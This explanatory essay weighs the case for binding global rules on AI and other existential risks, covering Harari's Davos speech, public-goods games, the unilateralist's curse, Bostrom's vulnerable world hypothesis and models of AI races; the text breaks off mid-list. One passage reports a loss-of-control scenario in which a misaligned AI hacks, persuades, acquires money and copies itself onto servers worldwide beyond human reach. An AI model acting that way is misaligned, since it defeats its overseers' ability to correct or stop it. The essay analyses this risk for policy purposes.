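# Global governance of AI and other existential risks: the case for binding common rules

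## What is the argument for global rules?

Some dangers could harm every country in the world, whichever country causes them. Nuclear war is the oldest example. An engineered pandemic, or an artificial intelligence (AI) that people can no longer control, would be another. Many writers conclude that countries can manage such dangers only under common rules. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, made the case in about twenty minutes. The text is a speech he gave that January to the World Economic Forum, an annual meeting of political and business leaders in the Swiss town of Davos. Without its examples, the argument runs roughly like this:

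1. Humanity faces three existential threats: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption, which for Harari means mainly AI and bioengineering.
2. No nation can prevent nuclear war, stop ecological collapse or regulate AI and bioengineering by itself.
3. Almost every country would rather not build killer robots or genetically engineer babies. But none trusts its rivals to hold back, so each tries to get there first.
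4. If that race goes on, humanity loses, whoever wins it.
5. So countries must cooperate, and they should do it through global rules.

Harari makes factual claims that the three threats could destroy humanity, that no nation can deal with them alone, and that everyone loses an AI race. Evidence could count against any of these. His claim about distrust concerns incentives, which can drive a race even if no government means harm. He imagines each government saying "We are the good guys" but racing anyway because it fears what the others might do.

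The last line draws two conclusions, one about cooperation and one about rules. The earlier lines, if true, give countries a strong reason to cooperate, but cooperation can be as loose as a phone call and need not involve rules that states must obey. Harari links the two by definition. He argues that people who love their country must cooperate with foreigners, that this makes them globalists, and that globalism means "a commitment to some global rules". He doesn't say that the rules should be legally binding or explain why looser cooperation would fail, though his point about distrust hints at a reason.

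### Which threats are existential?

Harari used the word "existential" loosely. In its stricter sense, an existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, for example through a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never recover. A war that killed a billion people would be the worst event in history, but it might not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, an estimate that appears in the Lowy Institute's *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge* (2023).

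Not everything on Harari's list meets this standard. The Lowy Institute article concedes that climate change may be existential or "merely" catastrophic, though its effects can drive other existential risks. A pandemic would qualify only if the disease spread easily enough and killed a large enough share of those infected. Mass unemployment, which took up a good part of the speech, would not qualify by itself.

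Countries need one another's help against many dangers that could never end humanity, but whether a risk is existential affects how much they should give up to reduce it. A government might accept foreign inspectors in its laboratories to avoid extinction but not to avoid a recession. Anyone who wants strict rules therefore has to show that the threat is existential.

### From lost jobs to lost control

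In the 2020 speech, Harari presented AI as a threat to jobs, privacy and the balance of power. He described a "useless class" of workers left behind by automation, rulers who monitor everyone all the time, and an arms race, led by China and the US, that would turn many other countries into "data colonies". He said he was not talking about robots rebelling against humans.

Loss of control has since become a main reason given for global rules, and Harari helped to make it one. He co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Bengio and his colleagues explain that developers train an AI system by rewarding certain behaviour, but the reward usually fails to capture everything they want, and the training data never covers every situation. So the system may end up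 pursuing something its developers did not intend. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could acquire money, win people's trust and copy itself onto servers around the world, much as computer worms do. People might then be unable to stop it.

It might not need to do any of that. Companies, governments and armies that fear falling behind may hand decisions over to AI systems, because having people check what the systems decide is expensive. Harari remarked in 2020 that authority was shifting from humans to algorithms. The worst outcome that Bengio and colleagues describe, by either route, is the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

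Supporters of global rules are mostly concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bengio and colleagues describe these as the few most powerful systems, trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. They see no fundamental reason why progress should stop at human-level ability. AI that far exceeded human ability in almost every field would be superintelligence.

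Researchers disagree about how likely such a loss of control is and how bad it would be. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a survey of the scientific evidence, noted that several hundred AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also pointed out that loss of control need not end in catastrophe, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without the internet collapsing. When the report appeared, researchers had described only in general terms how loss of control could lead to catastrophe.

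*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) responds to doubts about the likelihood of catastrophe by separating likelihood from severity. An unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough. To take an invented figure, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts on average to 80 million deaths, not counting the generations that would never be born. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss the risk as improbable, but a weaker one to people who think the 1% is itself a guess and the true figure might be a thousand times smaller.

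Official opinion has become more worried. In June 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). At Davos that January, Harari had changed his emphasis from 2020, saying that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent" (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). His point was that a person decides whether to use a knife to make a salad or to kill someone, but an AI system could make that choice itself.

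The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has shifted in much the same way. In 2017 he warned the General Assembly about AI's effect on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies", according to the UNRIC timeline. On 16 September 2026 he told reporters that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He gave nearly half of his remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He most likely used "runaway" to mean systems whose capabilities advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them, according to Rafizadeh's *Addressing Guterres’ triad of ‘existential threats’*.

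Guterres's list omits nuclear war, which came first on Harari's, and includes inequality as a separate item, which Harari treated largely as something AI would make worse. It is hard to see how inequality by itself could end humanity, but in an interview the next day, printed as Business Standard's *Preparing to leave office, UN chief reflects on a world* (2026), Guterres described it as a driver of instability and conflict. He also spoke of "at least three" existential problems, so little should be read into his omission of nuclear war. The treatment of AI changed more significantly. Harari had to use truck drivers and surveillance bracelets to explain to his audience why technology belonged beside nuclear weapons, while six years later the head of the UN could put "runaway" AI at the top of his list.

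This change repairs a weak point in the original argument. Harari said that it doesn't really matter who wins an AI arms race, because the loser will be humanity. But he compared the race to the nineteenth century, when a few countries such as Britain and Japan industrialised first and gained a great deal by conquering and exploiting most of the world. If the danger from AI is unemployment or foreign surveillance, a government could sensibly race for a similar advantage. If the danger is a system that nobody can control, the country that builds it first is no safer than the rest, so the leader in the race has as much reason as anyone to want rules. The claim that everyone loses therefore depends heavily on loss of control being a serious possibility. Someone who thinks it far-fetched can accept nearly everything else Harari said and still want their own country to race.

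### Why a nation cannot do it alone

A government can pass a law against a laboratory it considers dangerous and send the police to enforce it, but only within its own territory. Laboratories abroad are protected by the sovereignty of other states, meaning their legal authority over their own territory and affairs, which includes the right to refuse a treaty. The Lowy Institute article calls international relations "anarchic", in the sense that states have no ruler above them.

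The UN does not fill that role. Its Secretary-General has no army, no intelligence service and not much money. In the Business Standard piece, Guterres said his powers are to speak out and to bring the world's nations together. The Security Council can order sanctions and authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision. They include the US and China, the countries Harari named as leading the AI race.

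A world government, meaning a single authority above states that could make law and impose it by force, would remove the obstacle, but Harari said plainly that he was not proposing one. Without one, states and other actors manage shared problems through rules, institutions and habits, which together are called global governance. Some of its instruments commit a state much more than others. A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that consent to it, whereas a declaration is only a joint statement of intent, so a government that ignores a declaration may embarrass itself but breaks no law.

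A single nation can lower the risk, though it can't make itself safe while others carry on. The Lowy Institute article collects proposals that need no foreign consent, including a parliamentary commissioner for New Zealand, a national institute for extreme risks in the UK and an interagency taskforce in the US. With AI, one country might be able to do a lot more. Rafizadeh notes that the US has the large majority of top-tier computing power, with China a distant second. The US could probably slow frontier AI development considerably by restraining its own companies, at least until others caught up.

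In January 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that neither one power calling the shots nor two powers dividing the world into spheres of influence would solve global problems (*Press Conference by Secretary-General António Guterres at United Nations Headquarters*, 2026). He was speaking about global problems in general, and the remark doesn't show that an agreement between the two leading AI powers would be useless.

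### From cooperation to binding rules

Governments can cooperate a good deal on AI without binding commitments. In September 2026 the US proposed a mechanism for it and China to report AI incidents that bear on national security (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help states check on one another, and convene them when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Leaders and officials from at least 18 other countries endorsed the call, according to Asianet Newsable (2026), whose list of endorsers includes neither the US nor China. The call is a declaration, so it does not oblige the governments that endorse it to act.

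Guterres himself made similar requests in his farewell address to the General Assembly the next day. He asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging risks, cooperate on testing and "work towards common safeguards that protect us all". Slodkowski reported that he also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. Such a framework might or might not contain binding rules. According to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), he appealed to AI rivals to manage their shared risks together, as the Cold War rivals had done.

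One argument for global rules rests on precedent. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world had met earlier dangerous technologies, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by "agreeing to rules, building institutions" (UN News, 2025). Bengio and colleagues reason similarly from medicines, finance and nuclear energy, and they call for national institutions and international governance that can enforce standards. These precedents are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Oversight of medicines and banks works largely because governments have authority over the companies concerned, and no government has authority over states. Bengio and colleagues themselves insist that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it can act on its own, improve explosively and behave adversarially.

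The better argument for binding rules is that governments distrust each other. A government that holds back only while it believes its rivals are doing the same can rely very little on their friendly statements. Guterres made a similar point when he said that voluntary pauses in AI development would not work if only a few countries took part, as Global Issues reported. His objection supports wide membership but leaves open whether members should be legally bound. Advocates of binding rules still have to show that voluntary arrangements fail even when many countries join them.

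The advocate also has to show that a legal duty would make rivals trust each other more, which is difficult. A state that breaks a treaty is punished only if the other parties choose to act, and sometimes they do nothing. Guterres complained in the Business Standard interview that powerful countries were violating international law with impunity, and that others reasoned, "If superpowers can violate the law, why can't we?" A government that doubts its rival's promises has some reason to doubt that the rival will keep to a treaty, unless it can see what the rival is doing and penalize violations.

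## Why do countries acting separately do too little about existential risk?

A global public good is something that benefits every country, including those that did not help pay for it. Safety from existential risk is one of the purest examples. A measure that stops an engineered pandemic from killing everyone also protects countries that spent nothing on it, so no one can get those countries to contribute by threatening to exclude them.

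Economists expect countries to supply too little of such goods. To see why, suppose there are ten countries, and a safety measure would cost 6 and give each of them a benefit of 2. The measure is worth 20 to the world, but a country that paid for it alone would spend 6 to gain 2. So no country takes the measure by itself, and the world misses a net gain of 14.

The ten countries could split the cost of 6 equally, paying 0.6 each and coming out 1.4 ahead. But each would do better if the other nine paid, because it would get the full benefit of 2 for nothing. Enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others is called free riding. It need not prevent action in this example, since four countries could pay 1.5 each and still come out 0.5 ahead, even with six free riders. A single country that stood to gain 7 would be willing to pay the whole cost itself. The problem is worst when many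 countries each gain a little and no small group gains enough to justify paying the full cost.

The problem also gets worse when each country must decide on its own measure. Suppose each of the ten can spend 6 on a measure that gives every country a benefit of 2. If all ten act, each receives 20 and pays 6, so it comes out 14 ahead. But whatever the others do, a country's own measure costs it 6 and brings it only 2, so it is 4 better off doing nothing. If they all reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of 14. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) points out that an international system with no ruler may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for everyone, and that if countries play the game only once, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good". Real countries interact repeatedly, so they have some chance to reward and punish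 one another.

### Whose effort counts?

The ten-country example assumes that every country's effort counts equally, which is often false. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett separates goods that depend on everyone's combined effort from those that depend on the weakest contributor, those that one strong contributor can supply, and those that depend on states holding back. The economist Todd Sandler uses much the same categories. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n countries and G is how much of the good everyone gets.

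| Type | Formula | G if three countries make efforts of 5, 3 and 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 9 | Limiting climate change |
| Weakest link | G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 1 | Eradicating a disease |
| Best single effort | G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 5 | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Mutual restraint | G = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ, where r is 1 for a state that holds back and 0 for one that does not | Does not apply: G is 1 if all hold back, otherwise 0 | Not using nuclear weapons |

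The formula for mutual restraint is a simplification. It fits cases where one breach undoes everyone else's restraint, but with some kinds of restraint, such as burning less coal, each country's contribution adds to the total, as with any other effort.

Climate change comes closest to the ten-country example. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with the whole world. Eradicating a disease, by contrast, requires every country to succeed. While smallpox circulated in even one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. Rich countries that had already got rid of it could not change that by spending more at home, so they did better to help the countries that were struggling. Countries also have a stronger incentive to do their part. Suppose eradication is worth 2 to each country and costs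 each one 1. If the other nine have finished, the tenth pays 1 and gets 2, so it wants to finish too. If it expects even one of the others to fail, it would be paying 1 for nothing. Countries in this position mostly need money and reassurance, and threats matter less.

Asteroid defence needs very little cooperation. If a country expects to lose 50 units in an impact and can deflect the asteroid for 6, it will do so even if nobody else contributes, and the other countries will be protected without paying. Barrett says states can supply such goods "unilaterally or minilaterally", meaning alone or in a small group. Some coordination would still be wise, because two rich countries might each wait for the other to pay, and a botched deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another. But a treaty binding nearly 200 states would add little. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?*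 (2007), a summary of a talk by Barrett, compares asteroids with polio, climate change and the coordination of international time to show how countries' incentives differ.

In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) argues that fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI create planet-level dangers that need planet-level solutions. Not every planet-level danger needs such a solution, however. An asteroid could threaten the whole planet, for example, but one country could remove that danger alone.

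AI safety involves several different public goods. If a laboratory found a reliable way to control very capable AI systems and published it, everyone could use it. One successful effort would be enough, so one rich government could sensibly fund the research alone. Getting every developer to use the method is a weakest-link problem. If one careless developer's system could escape and do irreversible harm everywhere, the world would be only as safe as that developer. If nobody has found such a method and the safe course is to leave certain systems unbuilt, the good required is mutual restraint. This is harder to secure than disease eradication, because a state may gain an advantage over its rivals by breaking the ban when all the others observe it.

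The argument for binding AI rules therefore rests on the weakest-link and restraint cases. Both assume, perhaps wrongly, that well-controlled AI systems could not reliably contain a rogue one. If they could, the strongest defender would matter more than the most careless developer, and AI would be more like the asteroid case. The weakest link also matters only among those able to build dangerous systems, and there may be few of them.

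### Benefits to people not yet born

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that the world provides too little existential safety because the benefits are spread across generations as well as countries. Suppose the measure in the first example cost 30 instead of 6. The ten countries together would still gain only 20, so even a world government would reject it if it cared only about people now alive. If later generations would gain another 200, the total benefit would far exceed the cost, but those generations cannot pay, vote or sign a treaty.

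Even if ten governments trusted one another completely and stopped free riding, they could still spend too little on safety, because none of them represents the people of the year 2200. How much this matters depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist. Someone who gives them none will think free riding between countries is the whole problem. Most people give their descendants at least some weight, and a government that did the same would have a reason to pay for safety even without a treaty.

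### The unilateralist's curse

Self-interest explains the shortfall in all these examples. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that would remain even if every government wanted only what was best for the world. In its hypothetical example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen judge that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but one disagrees and releases them, lowering the Earth's average temperature by almost a degree.

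Countries can misjudge a risky action even when none of them is selfish or reckless. Each honestly estimates the action's net benefit, but some estimates are too high and others too low. When any country can act alone, the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action is taken, and every country is exposed to the result. The more countries there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be from the truth.

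Let p be the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one, and let N be the number of actors. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them avoid the mistake is (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one makes it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five actors each have an independent 5% chance of a fatal misjudgement, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With twenty actors, it is about 64%. In a 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove that this chance keeps rising towards certainty as the number of actors grows, unless the step is so obviously bad that nobody could misjudge it.

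Real governments don't judge independently. They read the same research, consult many of the same experts and copy one another. If all five always reached the same judgement, they would in effect act as one, and the chance of a mistake would fall to 5%. If they shared a judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 14%. The 23% figure for independent judgement is close to the worst case, since the chance can be at most 25%, and only if no two actors ever made the mistake at once. The lower figures are only partly reassuring, because when actors who think alike make a mistake, they all make it and no one is left to object.

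Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Actors can do this by pooling evidence, though some evidence is too dangerous to share and people often still disagree after sharing it. They can also demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In Bostrom and colleagues' mathematical model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the benefit at more than zero, but with four actors, each should wait until its estimate is one standard deviation above zero. That calculation also assumes that the actors' errors are independent. A commenter on a forum post, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, singled out this assumption as essential to the similar result there, and thought discussion was clearly better.

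The actors can also obey a common decision, such as a majority vote, while privately disagreeing with it. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The halt lasted until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. It is an example of restraint without a treaty, but these scientists shared a profession and a country.

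Obeying national law does not solve the problem when the consequences of research cross borders. Even if all researchers follow their own country's law, the country with the most favorable view of the research will probably allow it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor's decision affects everyone, then reappears between nations. This is an argument for international rules, even among friendly governments.

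However, requiring everyone's consent to a rule creates the reverse problem, because the party with the most pessimistic estimate can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the examples of treaties that every signatory must ratify and the vetoes of the Security Council's five permanent members. If each of five states had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good treaty, the treaty would fail about 23% of the time. If all 193 UN members had to agree, each with the same chance of error, it would fail almost every time. So anyone who uses the curse to argue for global rules should want rules that can take effect without every country's agreement, even though a state that refuses to join would not be legally bound.

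### Does the curse matter in practice?

Critics of the principle of conformity point out that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

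Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. They also suggest that people in the past deferred too much to authority, so a bias towards acting alone happened to bring them nearer to the right balance. This is a fair reply, but it makes the principle depend on which bias is stronger in a given field, which they do not measure. The examples of heroism also have little bearing on existential risk, because people usually survive an unwise leak and can learn from it, even if it does great damage.

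Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it matters often. He thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because governments settle such matters through long, tedious negotiations in which they also share information. Many institutions can cope with individual optimism. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers.

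Armstrong makes exceptions for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he says future AI is all three. By his argument, the curse matters less in general but still applies to AI. Governments have begun to regulate AI since he wrote in 2016, but regulation helps only if someone can catch a mistake before it spreads, as researchers can in a drug trial. If an AI system has already escaped human control, it may be too late to correct the developer's overly optimistic judgment.

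### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Both the public-goods argument and the curse start from a known danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies that nobody has invented yet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom thinks many cities would be gone if glass, metal and a battery had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion.

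His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where national security is at stake.
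- People and governments have very varied motives. Many follow their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, so an event could meet his standard without being existential. He chose the lower bar because he thinks disasters short of extinction could also justify drastic measures. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

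How a technology makes the world vulnerable determines whether the remedy is policing within states or governance between them. In a Type-1 vulnerability, which Bostrom nicknames "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it. If one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide. Deterrence cannot stop them, so states would need extremely reliable policing. Bostrom has in mind very intensive surveillance, which has obvious dangers of its own. Global governance would also be necessary if some states refused to police their territory, since one unpoliced territory could be enough for someone to cause mass destruction. In Barrett's terms, this is a weakest-link problem.

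In a Type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could track and destroy the other's missile submarines, so that whoever fired first would survive. Domestic policing does little to prevent this because the danger comes from governments themselves. It might even make things worse, because states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their citizens fought the bloodiest wars. Global governance could help by securing mutual restraint, for instance through a ban on the weapons, enforced by inspections.

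A Type-2b vulnerability, "worse global warming", comes from many actors each doing slight damage. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, in which temperatures would rise by 15 or 20 degrees. Here states need global governance to stop them from free riding on one another's emissions cuts. They rarely need intensive surveillance at home, because they can penalise polluters afterwards and the few who escape punishment do little harm.

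Bostrom adds a Type-0 vulnerability for sheer bad luck, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth. In this case, everyone involved has cooperated and weighed the risks but wrongly judged the experiment worthwhile. Neither policing nor a treaty would fix a mistake that everyone shares, though more careful research might.

AI could make the world vulnerable in more than one of these ways. In a note, Bostrom treats a race to superintelligence as a possible Type-2a case, in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take more risk. But a freely available AI model that could guide a lone person through making a pandemic virus would be closer to Type-1. To stop that person, a treaty would have to oblige states to control what people within their borders could obtain and do, because restraining the governments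 of the US and China would not be enough.

### Should governments wait until they see the danger?

Bostrom argues that if governments wait to strengthen global governance until a specific black ball comes into view, they may not have enough time. They have to explain why they need an agreement, negotiate it, win over opponents at home and set up institutions, which can take decades. He notes that both superpowers accepted the danger of nuclear war, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bess is more optimistic. He expects states to build a system of collective security by small steps over the next century, and he cites Western Europe, where countries that had fought for centuries formed a partial union within about four decades. The European example shows that sovereign states can bind themselves closely, but four decades would be too slow if a technology became dangerous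 within five years.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. He argues that inventions build on earlier ones, so researchers could map the possible paths of technology, find the dangerous ones in advance and avoid them. He expects critics to say that this is too complicated, and answers that people have often wrongly declared technical problems impossible, but that is not much evidence that this one is possible. Bostrom also allows that people get clues about where the dangers lie, and he recommends slowing harmful technologies while speeding up protective ones. But a map alone would not stop a country that saw a dangerous path and wanted to take it.

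Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule increases the number of people willing to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. If he is right, a harsh policing system could produce some of the people it is meant to catch. His main illustration is fictional, so the size of the effect is unknown. Bostrom's paper contains a partial answer, which is that halving the number of such people might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because even a handful would be too many if the technology were destructive enough.

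The bigger difficulty for the case for binding rules is that Bostrom's argument implies little about treaties. He says a vulnerable world needs the power to stop the worst conflicts between states, and he notes that one dominant superpower could in theory provide it by imposing its will on everyone else. He also suggests starting with narrow measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. A government could accept his whole analysis and choose either of these options over a treaty.

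## Why do states race when all would be safer if none did?

According to Harari, countries race because "we can't trust our rivals" to hold back. Such distrust can have two different causes, and game theorists model each with its own game. The rival may stand to gain by racing whatever anyone else does, or it may be willing to hold back and be racing only because it has the same fear.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The two games differ only in what a country gets if it races alone.

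| A country's payoff if it... | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| restrains | 3 | 0 |
| races (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| races (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the example with ten countries, a country is better off racing whatever its rival does, here by 1. Trust does not help, because a government that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

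The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Here a lone racer gets only 2, so a country does best by doing whatever its rival does. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Then the expected payoffs are:

- Restraint: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q
- Racing: 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q

Suppose a government gets a payoff of 3 if it and its rival both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If the rival will hold back with probability q, the government can expect 3q from restraint and 1 + q from racing, so restraint is better when q is more than 50%. If holding back alone gave −3 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner would dominate the other side, the government would need to be more than 80% sure that its rival would hold back.

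To work in the prisoner's dilemma, a rule has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing against a country that holds back would cut the payoff from 4 to 2, which turns the game into a stag hunt. A penalty of more than 1 for racing, whatever the other country does, would always make restraint the better choice, but two countries that are both racing would have difficulty punishing each other.

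In the stag hunt, a rule can work without penalties if it gives each side reason to believe the other will probably hold back. A declaration could do that if both sides believed it. But a country that has secretly decided to race also has a reason to promise restraint, because its payoff is 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival races. Governments will therefore want some way to check that promises are being kept.

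Harari's wording fits the stag hunt better, since his governments don't want the weapons and only fear coming second. With AI, a government that expects a controllable system and lasting supremacy would value winning the race at about 4, while one that expects to lose control of the system would value it at 2 or less.

### Mistaking one game for the other

Governments cannot be sure what other governments want. When one country arms or speeds up its research to protect itself, it makes others less safe, and they respond by doing the same. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. In 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China, while China was spending heavily on making its own. Each government could see its own policy as defensive and the other's as preparation for a race. Two countries that would both accept mutual restraint can therefore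 each come to believe that the other would refuse it.

The first atomic bomb is the usual example. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, though some worried until the first test. The US pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. The US government might have continued even with that knowledge, since a country at war has other uses for such a weapon.

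### A race in which safety costs speed

The two games offer only two choices, but a developer can take more care or less. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model a race to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
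3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

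Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds a risk of ε to the cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

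s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the safety level, unless the teams can still afford complete safety.

If instead every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the best two, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If the best two teams are equally capable, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain.

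In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take fewer precautions. Putting numbers into the formulas in *Racing to the precipice* gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
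| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity and a greater reward for skill always reduce the risk. Extra teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. Teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities, even their own, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". If teams that know their own capability also learn their rivals', the risk rises further in the first three rows, though very slightly in the third, and falls in the last.

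### What later models change

The curse depends heavily on two assumptions, which are that the team with the highest score always wins and that teams choose their safety level once, with no chance to react. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the first by adding luck. In their model, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

P = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where k is a state's performance and m is how decisive the race is. A performance lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and more than 99% if m is 10. Public knowledge of capabilities still has the bad effect that closely matched states cut corners. But states that find they are far apart compete less, and this good effect is the larger one unless the race is very decisive. So it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

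Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the second assumption. Their two firms can race, slow down or pause at any moment, and each can see what the other has done. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The alternative to racing is "pacing", which roughly means advancing no faster than safety research does. What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is:

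- If the risk is low, they race. They both earn more that way than by pacing, so they face no dilemma, though the public might.
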